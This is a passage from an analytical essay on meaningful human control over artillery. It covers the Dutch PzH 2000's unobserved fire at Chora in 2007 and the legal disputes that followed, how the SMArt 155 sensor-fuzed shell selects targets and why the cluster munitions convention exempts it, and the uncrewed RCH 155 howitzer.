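In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) looked at how soldiers, pilots and ship's officers use existing weapons and identified three shared elements that can serve as a test of human control. The people involved make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that they act lawfully. The designers have built and tested the weapon so that trained users can control it effectively.

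| Person | Informed, conscious decision? | Enough information to judge lawfulness? | Tested weapon and trained user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Yes, about the target and the request for fire | Often the best view of the target, less knowledge of the wider battle | Usually, but untrained soldiers can also call for fire |
| Fire direction staff | Yes, about the ammunition and method | Only as good as the observer's report | Yes, in armies that train them well |
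| Approving commander | Yes, if approval requires an actual answer | Usually enough, if the report is sound | Depends on knowing what artillery can and cannot hit |
| Gun commander | Only about carrying out the command | Not about the target, sometimes about the shell and fuze | Yes |
| Gunner and loader | Only about handling the gun | No | Yes |

On their own, the people in the turret fail the first two elements. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate such a failure with a person in a closed room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and so fires a weapon without knowing it. A crew that responds to a fire command is uncomfortably close to this, although the gunners know that they are firing a howitzer and have good reason to believe that a responsible officer has approved the target. If a careful commander switched on the light, there would be human control over the weapon, but the commander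 would hold it. The crew's position is therefore acceptable only as long as its belief about the people behind the command is true, which would be harder to know if software generated the command.

Horowitz and Scharre allow for this kind of dependence. When one person chooses the target and another releases the weapon, each is responsible for their own part, and neither needs complete information. They add that relying on others "does not mean blind trust". It is hard to see how a howitzer crew could avoid blind trust in the middle of a fire mission unless they already had grounds for trust. Much of that has to come from training and from experience of whether the staff of the fire direction centre take questions seriously.

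The gun does well on the third element. Hercules reports that four prototypes went through two years of trials, driving 20,000 km and firing more than 8,000 rounds, with cold-weather tests in Canada and hot-weather tests in Arizona. *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022), by a Dutch defence working group, the Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik, gives a legal assessment of the satellite-guided Excalibur shell for use in the howitzer and lists American test reports among its references. But trials of a gun do not test the people who supply its targets. Hercules described fire support as a chain that is only as effective as its weakest link, and the Dutch army bought the PzH 2000 because the old gun was about to become that link. With a fast and accurate howitzer, the weakest link is more likely to be the information about the target.

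An ordinary howitzer was always likely to pass this test, because Horowitz and Scharre consider a definition impractical if it would rule out weapons that armies now use without controversy. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, called for a stricter standard, under which a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. No gun firing ordinary shells can meet that standard once the shell has left the barrel. Horowitz and Scharre object that a sling could not meet it either. They are right that the standard would condemn most of the history of warfare, but their method cannot show whether established practice is good enough.

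### Control by an organisation

Merel Ekelhof argues that control is spread across an organisation. In her ICRC article, she suggests testing whether the military organisation as a whole can ensure meaningful control, instead of whether the person at the trigger has it. As she explained at the 2016 meeting, NATO divides targeting into six phases. A commander sets objectives, and staff develop and validate targets, analyse the available weapons, and match weapons to targets. A unit then plans and carries out the attack, and someone assesses the result. A howitzer crew is involved in only part of the fifth phase, the planning and execution of the attack.

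Ekelhof's account fits artillery at least as well as it fits the F-16 pilot in her example. Before a planned attack, the pilot receives a description of the target and an estimate of the harm to civilians. But on short-notice missions, she notes, a pilot may be told so little that even the type of target is unknown, and this is the howitzer crew's normal situation. *"New" Challenges for Future C2 (2025)*, a paper on army command and control, takes a similarly favourable view of the organisation, finding that standard command procedures already give commanders an acceptable, though not absolute, degree of meaningful human control.

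Spreading control among several people also spreads responsibility, and sometimes weakens it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) points out that people throughout the chain of command make moral decisions, each with the information available at their level at the time. It may then be difficult or even impossible to hold a single person morally responsible for the result. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that a chain of responsibility always exists because human decisions always lead up to the use of a weapon, and that nobody can hide this chain by pretending that no human decided.

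The two positions are compatible, because a chain of responsible people can exist without any of them being to blame for the outcome. Suppose an observer reports a house as a firing position, an officer approves the mission based on that report, and the crew hits the house exactly, but it turns out to be full of civilians. An investigator can ask whether the observer was careless and whether the officer should have asked for more information. If both acted reasonably, nobody is culpable, as can happen with any weapon, but the officer who authorised the attack still has to explain why.

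For Moyes, control can be distributed only if knowledge of the objective, the weapon and the surroundings comes together at some point, well enough for a person to make an informed judgement. In a fire mission, that point is normally the approval, so the howitzer's chain can answer the objection about responsibility only if someone actually decides to approve the request. Dullum and colleagues, however, describe units that use "passive approval", under which a request counts as approved unless somebody explicitly denies it. They call the practice uncommon in some forces and generally discouraged, particularly where it could harm civilians. The observer may count on headquarters to check the request while the staff there are busy with something else. The guns then fire without anyone having consciously authorised the attack, even though there is a human at every link in the chain.

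## What did combat use show about the machine and about the decision?

Combat has tested both whether the PzH 2000 keeps working under heavy use and whether the people who direct it choose lawful targets. Dutch crews first fired the gun in combat in Afghanistan in 2006, and German crews followed there in 2010, but its hardest mechanical test began in Ukraine in 2022. The best evidence about targeting decisions comes from June 2007, when Dutch forces defended Chora, a district in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Members of parliament, journalists and bereaved families have since made much of the official file on that battle public.

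### Heavy use in Ukraine

The gun's designers planned for about 100 rounds a day. Ukrainian crews fired well over that, and in July 2022, weeks after the first deliveries, Der Spiegel reported that some howitzers were displaying error messages. Loading mechanisms failed under the strain, but the barrels lasted far longer than expected.

A broken loader slows a crew down, but it does not send a shell to the wrong place. Barrel wear could do more harm, because shells tend to leave a worn barrel more slowly, but the muzzle radar lets the computer correct for this in later rounds. The known failures in Ukraine therefore limited how much the guns could fire. There is no known case of the automation aiming a gun at something nobody had ordered it to hit, though an army at war has little reason to publicise such an error.

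### The decision to hold Chora

The Dutch soldiers in Uruzgan belonged to ISAF, the NATO-led force that supported the Afghan government. The fullest public account of the battle is C-CONTCO's *After Action Review van de gebeurtenissen in Chora* (2007), an inquiry by the commander of the Dutch contingent in Afghanistan. In early June, two Dutch platoons and a company staff were based at the White Compound, the district's administrative centre. Intelligence reports described Taliban fighters gathering around the valley, and the Dutch estimated that the Taliban had 800 to 1,000 fighters in the region.

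During the night of 15 to 16 June, the crew of a fighter aircraft saw columns of 60 to 70 people moving on foot east of the valley. The company commander asked permission to attack them from the air, but his superiors refused. According to the legal adviser's explanation in Task Force Uruzgan's *AAR over periode 16-17 Juni 2007* (2007), the staff were almost certain that the Taliban were massing for an attack, but did not consider the people in the columns positively identified. A few hours later, the Taliban attacked police posts on both sides of the valley.

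By the evening of 16 June, the defenders held about four square kilometres and the only road out. The Taliban were less than two kilometres from the White Compound, and their radio traffic indicated that they meant to take it. Around 18:30 the fighting died down, and the company commander asked headquarters how important Chora was. The task force commander, Colonel Hans van Griensven, had about half an hour to decide whether to withdraw.

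He decided before 20:00 that his troops would stay and defend the town with all necessary means. Reinforcements could not arrive that night. To retreat, the troops would have had to take a single road in the dark, and it might have been mined. Reports were also coming in that the Taliban were killing government supporters. The legal adviser agreed that an attack was imminent, so the task force could act in self-defence, but warned that defending Chora could increase the risk to civilians, particularly if the Taliban mixed with the population. By his account, those at the meeting considered military necessity, proportionality and humanity. They did not explicitly discuss distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military targets, but they agreed to do their utmost to avoid civilian casualties.

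Headquarters, in the provincial capital of Tarin Kowt, did not have an accurate picture of the situation. The battle group's commander thought heavy fighting was still going on around Chora when it had subsided. C-CONTCO concluded that this made no difference, because the commanders were mainly thinking about what could happen later that night. That is plausible, but headquarters was wrong about the Dutch troops' own position, and it had much better information about that than about the villages held by the Taliban.

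Estimates of the enemy's strength also varied. In written answers to parliamentary questions, the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld-Schouten, later gave estimates ranging from 300–350 to 800–1,000 fighters, partly worked out in hindsight (Karabulut, Van Dijk and Bijleveld-Schouten, 2021, *Vragen van de leden Karabulut en Jasper van Dijk (beiden SP)*). A finance officer's memo, Task Force Uruzgan's *Schadeherstel Chora* (2007), put the Taliban at only about 200. Even a much smaller force could have threatened three platoons, and a commander's decision is legally judged on the information available at the time.

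### Thirty-two shells without an observer

The staff divided the valley along a line on the map. Aircraft would attack targets east of the line, and the howitzer would fire into a strip west of it. The strip measured one kilometre by two if the map had the usual one-kilometre grid. Part of Qala-e-Ragh, the village that suffered most, lay inside the strip.

Between 20:00 and 21:00, the Dutch asked the governor, the police, the district chief and the village's tribal leader to tell civilians to leave. At about 21:00 the tribal leader reported that they had gone. The howitzer fired five rounds between 21:15 and 21:30 and another 27 between midnight and 02:00. No one observed the targets of these 32 rounds. The howitzer fired 134 rounds in the whole battle, including smoke and illumination shells, and C-CONTCO found that an observer had watched the target for all but those 32.

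The battle group's staff had planned the fire. Some targets were positions where soldiers had identified Taliban fighters during the day. Others were possible firing positions and suspected supply routes, which the staff inferred from how the Taliban had moved and fought in previous weeks. The fire was meant to harass the fighters and make it dangerous for them to advance in the dark.

To limit harm to civilians, the gun fired only one shell at each target instead of the usual several. In Ministerie van Defensie's *Chora* (2007), the legal director of the Dutch defence ministry mentions one exception, a target that received three shells. If both accounts are otherwise right, the 32 shells were aimed at 30 different targets.

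The range was about 31 km, and the shells had no guidance. According to the minister's answers in Karabulut and colleagues, the probable error at that distance was 90 metres along the line of fire and 16 metres across it. Probable error is the distance from the average point of impact within which half of the shells land. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviations are

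90 / 0.6745 ≈ 133 m and 16 / 0.6745 ≈ 24 m.

For a walled compound 40 metres square, with the average point of impact exactly at its centre, the chance that a single shell lands inside is then

0.12 × 0.60 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 per cent. Roughly one shell in six would land more than 180 metres too far or too short. The legal adviser was right that the staff knew the gun's spread, and they had used data from recent test firing to improve the aim. But knowing the spread of a gun does not reveal who is inside it. C-CONTCO counted 14 family compounds near the coordinates and could not establish whether any shell had hit one.

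After midnight, the gun fired about once every four and a half minutes, much more slowly than in the ten-round burst for which the PzH 2000 is known. The staff could have stopped it after any round, but they had no new information that might have made them do so, because nobody was watching the targets or reporting where the shells landed.

They also had reasons to doubt that the area was empty. The local leaders had told the Dutch that the women and children had left and that they had advised the remaining men to do the same, which implies that some men were still there. The legal adviser acknowledged that residents might not have received the warning, or might have ignored it or been held by the Taliban. The next morning, Dutch soldiers saw more than 200 civilians leaving the area. One group was carrying about 20 bodies, including those of women and children, in wheelbarrows and a tractor's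 trailer.

It is also unclear how much the regional commander, Van Griensven's superior, knew. The legal adviser wrote that the regional commander had approved the use of the howitzer without "eyes on target", but the adviser had not been able to follow the telephone call and relied on what Van Griensven said afterwards. The regional commander told C-CONTCO that Van Griensven had spoken of using artillery "in an exact way" and that they had not discussed the details. Van Griensven had the authority to decide without this approval, but the call is weak evidence that a second commander had considered the risk of firing without an observer.

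### How many people died, and what killed them

The Afghan Independent Human Rights Commission and the UN mission in Afghanistan sent a joint team to Uruzgan in early July. The team spent only three hours in Chora and could not reach the scene of the fighting. The joint report gives the conflicting figures the team collected, and the table compares the main ones with the Dutch count.

| Who made the estimate | People killed | Who they held responsible |
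|---|---|---|
| Van Griensven, citing ISAF figures | 35 to 70 | ISAF for some, the Taliban possibly for many |
| C-CONTCO | More than 50 | The Taliban for at least 15, otherwise undetermined |
| An Afghan construction charity, after two surveys | 60 | Mostly air strikes and shelling |
| The district governor and local elders | 88 | The Taliban for six, ISAF for the rest |
| AIHRC and UNAMA | 60 to 70 | Mostly ISAF, the Taliban for about a quarter or less |

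The figures do not all measure the same thing. C-CONTCO tried to count only civilians, while the human rights investigators thought a substantial number of the dead had probably been fighting for one side or the other. Families buried the dead within 24 hours, and there was no up-to-date population register, so a more exact total is unlikely. C-CONTCO also counted 67 wounded civilians, ten of them under 16.

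None of these estimates separates the howitzer's victims from those of the aircraft. C-CONTCO thought bombs had caused most of the civilian deaths for which ISAF was responsible. Aircraft dropped 28 guided bombs that night, 18 of them on six compounds in the inhabited area, and nearly all hit their targets. A howitzer shell contains far less explosive than the lightest aircraft bomb, and its fragments are dangerous to people in the open but do little damage to buildings.

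The argument is reasonable for families who stayed indoors but weaker for people who were fleeing. A member of parliament from Chora told the investigators that ISAF's shelling had killed one woman and injured two women and a boy. He did not say which weapon had fired the shells. He also remembered the district governor's warning coming at 22:00, half an hour after the howitzer had fired its first five rounds. If he was right, some villagers learned of the danger only after the shelling had begun.

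### Was it lawful to fire without seeing the target?

AIHRC and UNAMA found no serious violation of international humanitarian law by ISAF. They considered the warnings probably reasonable in the circumstances, although the tribal leader was fighting alongside 50 to 60 men and could not reach everyone. Some villagers also mentioned ISAF leaflets from earlier that year that advised people to stay at home if fighting broke out. The investigators concluded that the harm was probably not excessive, because a Taliban victory might have led to a massacre. They still had "real questions regarding the accuracy of ISAF's targeting". Their legal analysis does not discuss the missing observer.

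The commander of ISAF did consider that point, and he reached the opposite conclusion. He held that about two hours of artillery fire without direct observation had broken the law of war, because the Dutch had not distinguished sufficiently between military targets and civilian objects. The public prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie) has his report in its Chora file under the date 31 July 2007, and Dutch ministers described the finding to parliament that November in *Vragen van het lid Peters (GroenLinks)* (Peters, Verhagen and colleagues, 2007).

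The ISAF commander's superiors, NATO's supreme commander in Europe and its secretary general, took the advice of NATO's legal adviser and decided that the facts in the report did not support its conclusion. The Dutch government also rejected the conclusion. Ministerie van Defensie's *Inhoudsopgave en toelichting bijlagen bij beantwoording van de schriftelijke vragen* (2021) lists the report and NATO's replies as still classified, so the public knows the ISAF commander's reasoning mainly through a Dutch official who opposed it.

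That official was the defence ministry's legal director. According to his note, Ministerie van Defensie's *Chora*, the ISAF commander accepted that the Dutch had aimed at selected objects the enemy was using, and that the fire was proportionate to the threat. The commander objected to shooting without anyone guiding the fire onto the target, which he considered in itself a breach of the principle of distinction.

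The legal director answered by separating three layers of rules. The strictest were ISAF's own orders, including a directive that required an observer for indirect fire. The second layer was self-defence, where the directive did not apply, so the Dutch could have a firm rule about "eyes on target" and still fire without them. The third layer, international humanitarian law, applied throughout, but in the director's view it contains no general requirement that somebody guide each shell or watch it land. He thought the task force had met the law's actual requirements on choosing targets, warning civilians and avoiding excessive harm.

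The Dutch have the stronger argument about what the treaty requires. Article 57 imposes a duty to verify a target, and using an observer is one way to meet it, but the article does not require one. The task force had also shown restraint the night before. It had little time and few troops, and even the human rights investigators accepted that it had a good reason to defend the town. Community leaders in Chora later asked ISAF to stay.

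The defence is less convincing on whether the staff knew enough about each target. A position the Taliban had fired from that afternoon was a better target than a route they were suspected of using. Fighters also move, and by 02:00 some of the sightings must have been many hours old. C-CONTCO lists drones with infrared cameras among the task force's means of identifying targets but does not explain why none was watching the howitzer's targets that night.

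Dutch officials have also described the target in two ways that are hard to reconcile. C-CONTCO and the legal director emphasise that the staff had selected separate targets and fired single shells at nearly all of them. The legal adviser in Uruzgan argued that the concentration of Taliban made the whole area a military target, and the minister repeated in 2021 that the task force had designated the area as one. The difference matters because, with an error of 90 metres, a shell that missed a firing position may have landed beside somebody's house but would still have hit the target if the target was the whole area. Some operations staff called the area a "kill box", a term for a zone where forces may fire freely. C-CONTCO considered this a mistake that had not affected the choice of targets.

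Dutch prosecutors finished examining the case in 2008 and did not prosecute anyone. According to Karabulut and colleagues, the prosecutors saw no reason to investigate further after reading the military's reports, the human rights report, the ISAF commander's report and NATO's replies. When asked whether the prosecutors had spoken to victims or carried out research in Chora, the minister answered with this list of documents. The decision shows that the prosecutors found no grounds for a criminal inquiry in these documents, but it did not settle the disagreement about observation.

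In the same answers, the minister counted NATO among the bodies whose investigations had found that the task force complied with the law. That was the position of NATO's leadership, but the minister left out that the ISAF commander had found a violation by the artillery.

### What a more accurate gun would have changed

People made every important decision about the howitzer's fire at Chora. They chose the targets, limited the number of shells, set the times and decided to fire without an observer. No automated function is known to have failed, although nobody saw where the 32 shells landed.

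If the gun worked as designed, the dispute was only about the people and the information they had. An extra confirmation button in the turret or aiming by hand would not have helped, because the people with the authority to stop the firing had enough time to do so but did not know who was at the coordinates.

The Dutch government has drawn a more technical lesson. In its legal review of a guided 155 mm shell, Rijksoverheid (2022) notes that the howitzer's fire at Chora had attracted particular attention in the media and in court. It welcomes the new shell because it is more accurate and less likely to cause incidental harm. A guided shell would have removed much of the 90-metre error. The staff could then have hit a firing position and spared the house next to it, provided they could tell the two apart. But if they had fired at a suspected supply route with refugees on it, a guided shell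 would have landed closer to the refugees.

Chora therefore weakens the idea that human selection of targets is a sufficient safeguard, but it does not show that human selection is worthless. The same staff refused to bomb an unidentified column one night and accepted unobserved artillery fire the next. Both times, people judged how much uncertainty the situation justified. The second decision was controversial because the threat was greater and the information about each target was poorer.

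### The compound that aircraft destroyed

A court eventually ruled on one attack from that night, an air strike rather than howitzer fire. Early on 17 June, F-16s bombed a walled family compound that the Dutch had numbered 4131. Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024) puts the death toll at 11 or more, while *No appeal against judgment concerning bombing of Chora June 2007*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, puts it at 15 or more.

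Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour on 23 November 2022. Bamnios, *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online collection, gives the central passages in English. The court asked whether a reasonable commander could have decided to attack on the information available at the time. It took into account the extreme pressure on the task force, but noted that the aircraft had deliberately bombed a home several hours after the fighting had subsided. The state therefore had to explain as precisely as possible why the responsible commander had regarded the compound as a military target.

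The state could describe the attack in detail. The bombs fell at 03:10, 03:32 and 03:43, after an air controller on the roof of the White Compound had confirmed that the pilot was looking at the intended building. The controller reported the building as an enemy firing position, but the evidence for that was much weaker. A staff map showed enemy units in the area at 06:58 the previous morning, and a Dutch platoon had come under fire from the direction of the compound around noon. The Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District Afghanistan* mentions that Dutch units had also reported fire that day from a point about 800 metres away.

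These events took place about 20 and 15 hours before the bombing and did not establish that anyone had fired from inside the compound. The Taliban were on the move at the time, and one of the plaintiffs had told a journalist that they stayed only a few minutes. The state's lawyers conceded that the earlier fire could not justify the attack without more recent information. They argued that such information must have existed, perhaps about Taliban commanders hiding there, but could not say what it was or when it had arrived.

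The court considered this answer too vague, so it had to assume that there were insufficient grounds for treating the compound as a military target. It held that the bombing violated the principle of distinction and ordered the state to pay compensation. The judges said they were not finding that the compound was in fact a civilian object. They did not call the bombing a war crime or assess proportionality or precautions. According to the summary of the Dutch text, Rechtbank Den Haag (2022) also rejected the state's argument that the claim was too old, but held that the duty to investigate deaths under the European Convention on Human Rights did not apply.

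The ruling does not settle whether the PzH 2000's unobserved fire was lawful. The court was not asked to decide that, and the evidence for the howitzer's targets may have been different. The court's concern about old sightings is still relevant, because the staff had chosen some of the howitzer's targets from what soldiers had seen earlier that day. A court examining one of those targets might also ask what the staff had learned since the sighting.

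The government did not appeal. In the Ministerie van Defensie's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2023), the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, told parliament that the ministry had no further information to show that the compound had been a military target, and that this had been decisive. She wanted soldiers on future missions to have better support in recording decisions made under difficult conditions. The ministry maintained that the evidence must have been lost or destroyed, while the victims' lawyers thought it had probably never existed. After 15 years, an outsider could no longer tell whether the attack had been justified.

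Besides the times and coordinates of the strikes, a useful record would have to include what the person who chose the target knew, how recent that information was, who had checked it, and whether a soldier or software had first suggested the target. A log of the howitzer's firing from that period also exists, but when members of parliament asked for it in 2021, the minister refused to release it while the lawsuit was under way.

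## Does the decision stay human when the shell finds its own target or the crew leaves the turret?

The shells that the Dutch howitzer fired at Chora exploded where they landed, whatever was there. The PzH 2000 can also fire SMArt 155, a German shell that releases two smaller munitions, each of which searches for a vehicle and destroys itself if it finds none. With this shell, part of the choice of target is automated. The RCH 155 has the same gun in an uncrewed turret, where machinery does the manual work still left to the PzH 2000's crew, but this change does not affect who or what chooses the target.

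### How SMArt 155 finds a vehicle

SMArt 155 is a sensor-fuzed munition against tanks and other armoured vehicles, and the German army has had it since about 2000. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, a study for the consultancy Armament Research Services, explains how it works. The shell is unguided, so the crew fires it like any other. Over the target area, it ejects two submunitions through its base. Inflatable brakes slow them, and then a parachute opens above each one.

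As a submunition sinks, it rotates, and its sensors sweep the ground in an inward spiral. They measure infrared radiation, millimetre-wave radar echoes and the millimetre-wave radiation that objects give off. A processor compares the readings with stored profiles of vehicles. If they match, an explosive charge shapes a dish of tantalum, a dense metal, into a slug and drives it down at the top of the target, where the armour is usually weakest. Slugs of this kind typically travel at more than two kilometres a second.

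If nothing matches before the submunition reaches a set height, it destroys itself. It has both an electronic and a pyrotechnic mechanism for this. If both fail, the battery runs out and the submunition can no longer fire by itself.

Jenzen-Jones gives the search area as 35,000 square metres, about five football pitches. If it is circular, its radius is

√(35,000 / π) ≈ 106 m.

This is slightly more than the probable error of 90 metres along the line of fire at Chora, where the range was longer than SMArt 155 can reach. The sensors can therefore make up for much of an unguided shell's inaccuracy and for small movements by the target.

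People still make most of the choices in such a mission. An observer reports enemy vehicles, a commander approves the attack, and staff choose the coordinates and the moment. By ordering SMArt 155 instead of high explosive, they also choose a type of target, but nobody chooses the particular vehicle. If three tanks and a recovery vehicle are in the search area, the sensors and the stored profiles determine which of them the slugs hit. The engineers who wrote the profiles helped determine this years earlier, without knowing where or when an army would use the shell.

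Under the ICRC's definition, this makes the submunition an autonomous weapon. The PzH 2000 is therefore semi-autonomous with ordinary shells but delivers an autonomous weapon when it fires SMArt 155. This classification does not make the shell unlawful. The ICRC stressed in 2016 that it did not intend the definition as a prohibition, and that some existing weapons that fit the definition do not necessarily raise legal issues.

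A person could hardly confirm the target during the descent. BONUS, a similar Swedish and French shell whose submunitions fall on small wings, covers 32,000 square metres in less than four seconds. SMArt 155 descends more slowly on its parachutes, but it has no known link that would let anyone on the ground see what its sensors detect or stop it from firing.

### What a matching signature proves

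The stored profile protects civilians only as far as the sensors can tell their vehicles from military ones. BONUS has a laser that measures an object's shape, and the submunition rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. According to Jenzen-Jones, newer models are better at telling military vehicles from civilian ones, but most existing sensor-fuzed munitions can do so only to a limited extent. Even a perfect match would not show whether a tank's crew is trying to surrender, because the tank would have the same shape and much the same heat as one that is attacking.

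Ukrainian crews have fired SMArt 155 from the PzH 2000 since 2022, but there is no public count of what the submunitions hit. Better figures exist for SADARM, an American shell of similar design. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army fired 108 of these shells and credited them with destroying 48 vehicles. Each shell carried two submunitions, so that is about one vehicle for every four or five submunitions. The others may have found nothing, missed, hit a vehicle that was already burning or failed to work. At least one was left unexploded on the ground.

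These figures come from two officers of the artillery unit that fired the shells. They are good evidence that the weapon could destroy vehicles, but they don't show how many of those vehicles were the wrong targets. The same officers reported that commanders asked for SADARM instead of massed artillery fire against stationary vehicles. This is an advantage for civilians, because dozens of high-explosive shells around a parked tank endanger everyone nearby, while two submunitions that find no tank should destroy themselves in the air.

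Jenzen-Jones also asks whether a self-destructing warhead could still hit something below, which it might if it forms its slug as usual. Whether it does so is unclear from the manufacturers' descriptions. Claims about reliability also need caution. An American air controller said that the CBU-105, a guided bomb with sensor-fuzed warheads, had a "zero dud rate", but Jenzen-Jones considers that clearly false based on evidence from its use in war.

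### Why the ban on cluster munitions does not cover it

A cluster munition releases smaller explosive munitions over an area. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans the use, production and transfer of such weapons, and its basic definition, a munition that releases explosive submunitions of less than 20 kg each, would include SMArt 155. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes any munition that meets five conditions:

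1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, meaning that a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out for good.

Jenzen-Jones concludes that SMArt 155 meets all five. It carries two submunitions of 6 to 7 kg each. His list of specifications gives 36 to 37 kg for one submunition, which must be a mistake because the whole shell weighs 47.3 kg.

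The article's stated reason for the exclusion is "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". Older cluster munitions scattered large numbers of bomblets, and those that failed to explode could kill civilians years after a war. A shell whose two warheads each aim at one vehicle, and otherwise destroy or disable themselves, causes much less of either problem. Germany's army already owned SMArt 155, and German negotiators worked to keep it outside the definition. Some campaigners, including Handicap International, continued to call it a cluster munition.

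One could fairly argue that the third condition is a legal precedent for machine target selection. The states that adopted the convention knew that some munitions detect and engage objects by themselves, and they made this ability one of the requirements for an exemption.

However, the other conditions show that they were regulating something other than the quality of target selection. The CBU-105 carries 40 warheads that search for their own targets, and it is the most precisely delivered of the five munitions that Jenzen-Jones examined. The convention still bans it because it has too many warheads and each is too light, at about 3.4 kg. Similarly, ten BONUS submunitions are lawful in five shells but would be banned in one bomb, even though they would select targets in the same way.

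The third condition limits each submunition to one object, but it does not require that object to be military or say what a person must know before firing. These questions matter most for human control, and the general law of armed conflict covers them. The convention's preamble confirms that that law's principles still protect people in cases the treaty does not cover, so a commander who fires SMArt 155 at a busy road cannot use Article 2 as a defence.

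Delegates adopted the text in May 2008, six years before governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW, and several major military powers did not take part in the negotiations. The text is therefore weak evidence of what states believe about letting a machine choose its target. The exemption is more useful as an example of how to write a rule, because an inspector can check compliance by counting the submunitions in a shell, weighing them and testing their batteries.

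### Control before the shot

If nobody can intervene after a SMArt 155 shell is fired, any human control over it has to come earlier. Nathan Wood, who works on the ethics of autonomous weapons at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that such control can be meaningful even when the weapon then selects and engages targets without supervision. He compares this to setting a thermostat. The person who sets the temperature controls the heating, although the thermostat switches it on and off by itself.

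Wood describes two ways to limit a weapon. Operational constraints determine where and when it works, and targeting parameters determine what it can engage. His main example, which is close to SMArt 155, is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users should therefore keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks still are. The users' knowledge of the area makes up for the sensors' limitations.

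Wood is partly answering the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that a system under meaningful human control must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and doubt that autonomous weapons can. Wood replies that no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, because weapons do not make decisions. A grenade cannot detect who is in a room either, so the soldier has to consider that before throwing it. On this view, a person who uses SMArt 155 carelessly still controls it and is to blame for the result.

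*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint SIPRI and ICRC report, argues that a combination of three kinds of control is necessary. The table applies them to SMArt 155.

| Kind of control | What it means for SMArt 155 |
|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon, such as target type, area, duration and effects | Stored vehicle profiles, 35,000 square metres, a single descent, two warheads, self-destruction |
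| Limits on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out | Only what the commander knows or can arrange |
| Supervision and the ability to intervene | Possible until the gun fires, but not afterwards |

SMArt 155 does very well on the first kind of control but has none of the third once it is in flight. Its safety in a particular attack depends heavily on the second kind, which the manufacturer cannot build into the shell.

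### The vehicle that nobody chose

According to Boulanin and colleagues, a core problem with all autonomous weapons is that something in the surroundings triggers the attack, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, or the exact time and place. For SMArt 155, the uncertainty about time and place is small. A commander knows to within about 100 metres where a submunition will strike, if it strikes at all, and can estimate fairly closely when, but does not know what it will hit.

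Vehicles can also move while the shell is in the air. At 30 km/h, a vehicle can drive from the centre of the search area to its edge in about 13 seconds. The tank that an observer saw at the aiming point may therefore have left before the search begins, and a tractor may have entered the area.

Wood answers that users of many accepted weapons are in the same position. Nobody who fires long-range artillery or lays an anti-tank mine can foresee exactly what will be there when it explodes. If control required such foresight, he argues, all these weapons would be morally unacceptable. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about each object, but Wood does not address a difference between an ordinary shell and SMArt 155.

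Where an ordinary shell lands when it misses doesn't depend on who is there, but when SMArt 155's sensors make a mistake, they direct the slug at the wrong vehicle and will probably hit it. Before firing high explosive, the commander needs to know who is near the coordinates, including people in houses. SMArt 155 puts houses at much less risk, but the commander needs to know about every vehicle in the search area, or on its way there, that the sensors could mistake for a tank.

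At Chora, the Dutch staff who planned the howitzer's unobserved fire did not know how many civilians remained, and some civilians left the next morning with a tractor and trailer. Sensor-fuzed submunitions would not have targeted people on foot, and most would probably have found no target, since the Taliban had no tanks. But a tractor is the sort of vehicle Wood warns about in his example. He assumes that people who use autonomous weapons act in good faith. The Dutch staff may well have done so, but they still lacked the information his method of control requires.

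Setting limits in advance is a form of human control over SMArt 155 if someone has recently seen the area and has good reason to think the vehicles in it are military. Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow. A munition that searches a square of ten kilometres by ten covers nearly 3,000 times the area that one SMArt 155 submunition searches. If it stays in the air for hours, its user's knowledge of the area will be hours old. The user could set the same kinds of limits as an artillery commander but know far less about what the weapon might hit within them.

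SMArt 155's fixed profile also matters, because it lets an army test the shell against tractors, buses and bulldozers before a war and tell its commanders which ones the sensors confuse with tanks. Wood rules out weapons that continue to learn after release, because their users could no longer tell what they had authorised. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting made a similar point about weapons that adapt, arguing that commanders cannot fulfil their own legal obligations if they do not know when, how and where a machine will attack.

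### A turret without people

The RCH 155 ("remote controlled howitzer") takes the automation of the gun itself further. Its crew of two operates the gun from a few metres away, in the hull of a Boxer, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, and nobody sits in the turret behind them. According to Janes, the gun module is based on that of the PzH 2000, and Britain has ordered 72 of the howitzers. Germany ordered 80 in December 2025, for delivery from 2028.

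Ukraine received its first guns earlier than either. GAU's *RCH 155* (2026), a report by a group that tracks German military aid, confirmed the first deliveries in September 2026, about four years after Germany had promised them. The Polish technology site GeekWeek reports in *RCH 155, nowa artyleria z Niemiec, już jest "sprawdzona w boju"* that the howitzer has already been used in combat. That use is too recent to provide a record like the PzH 2000's.

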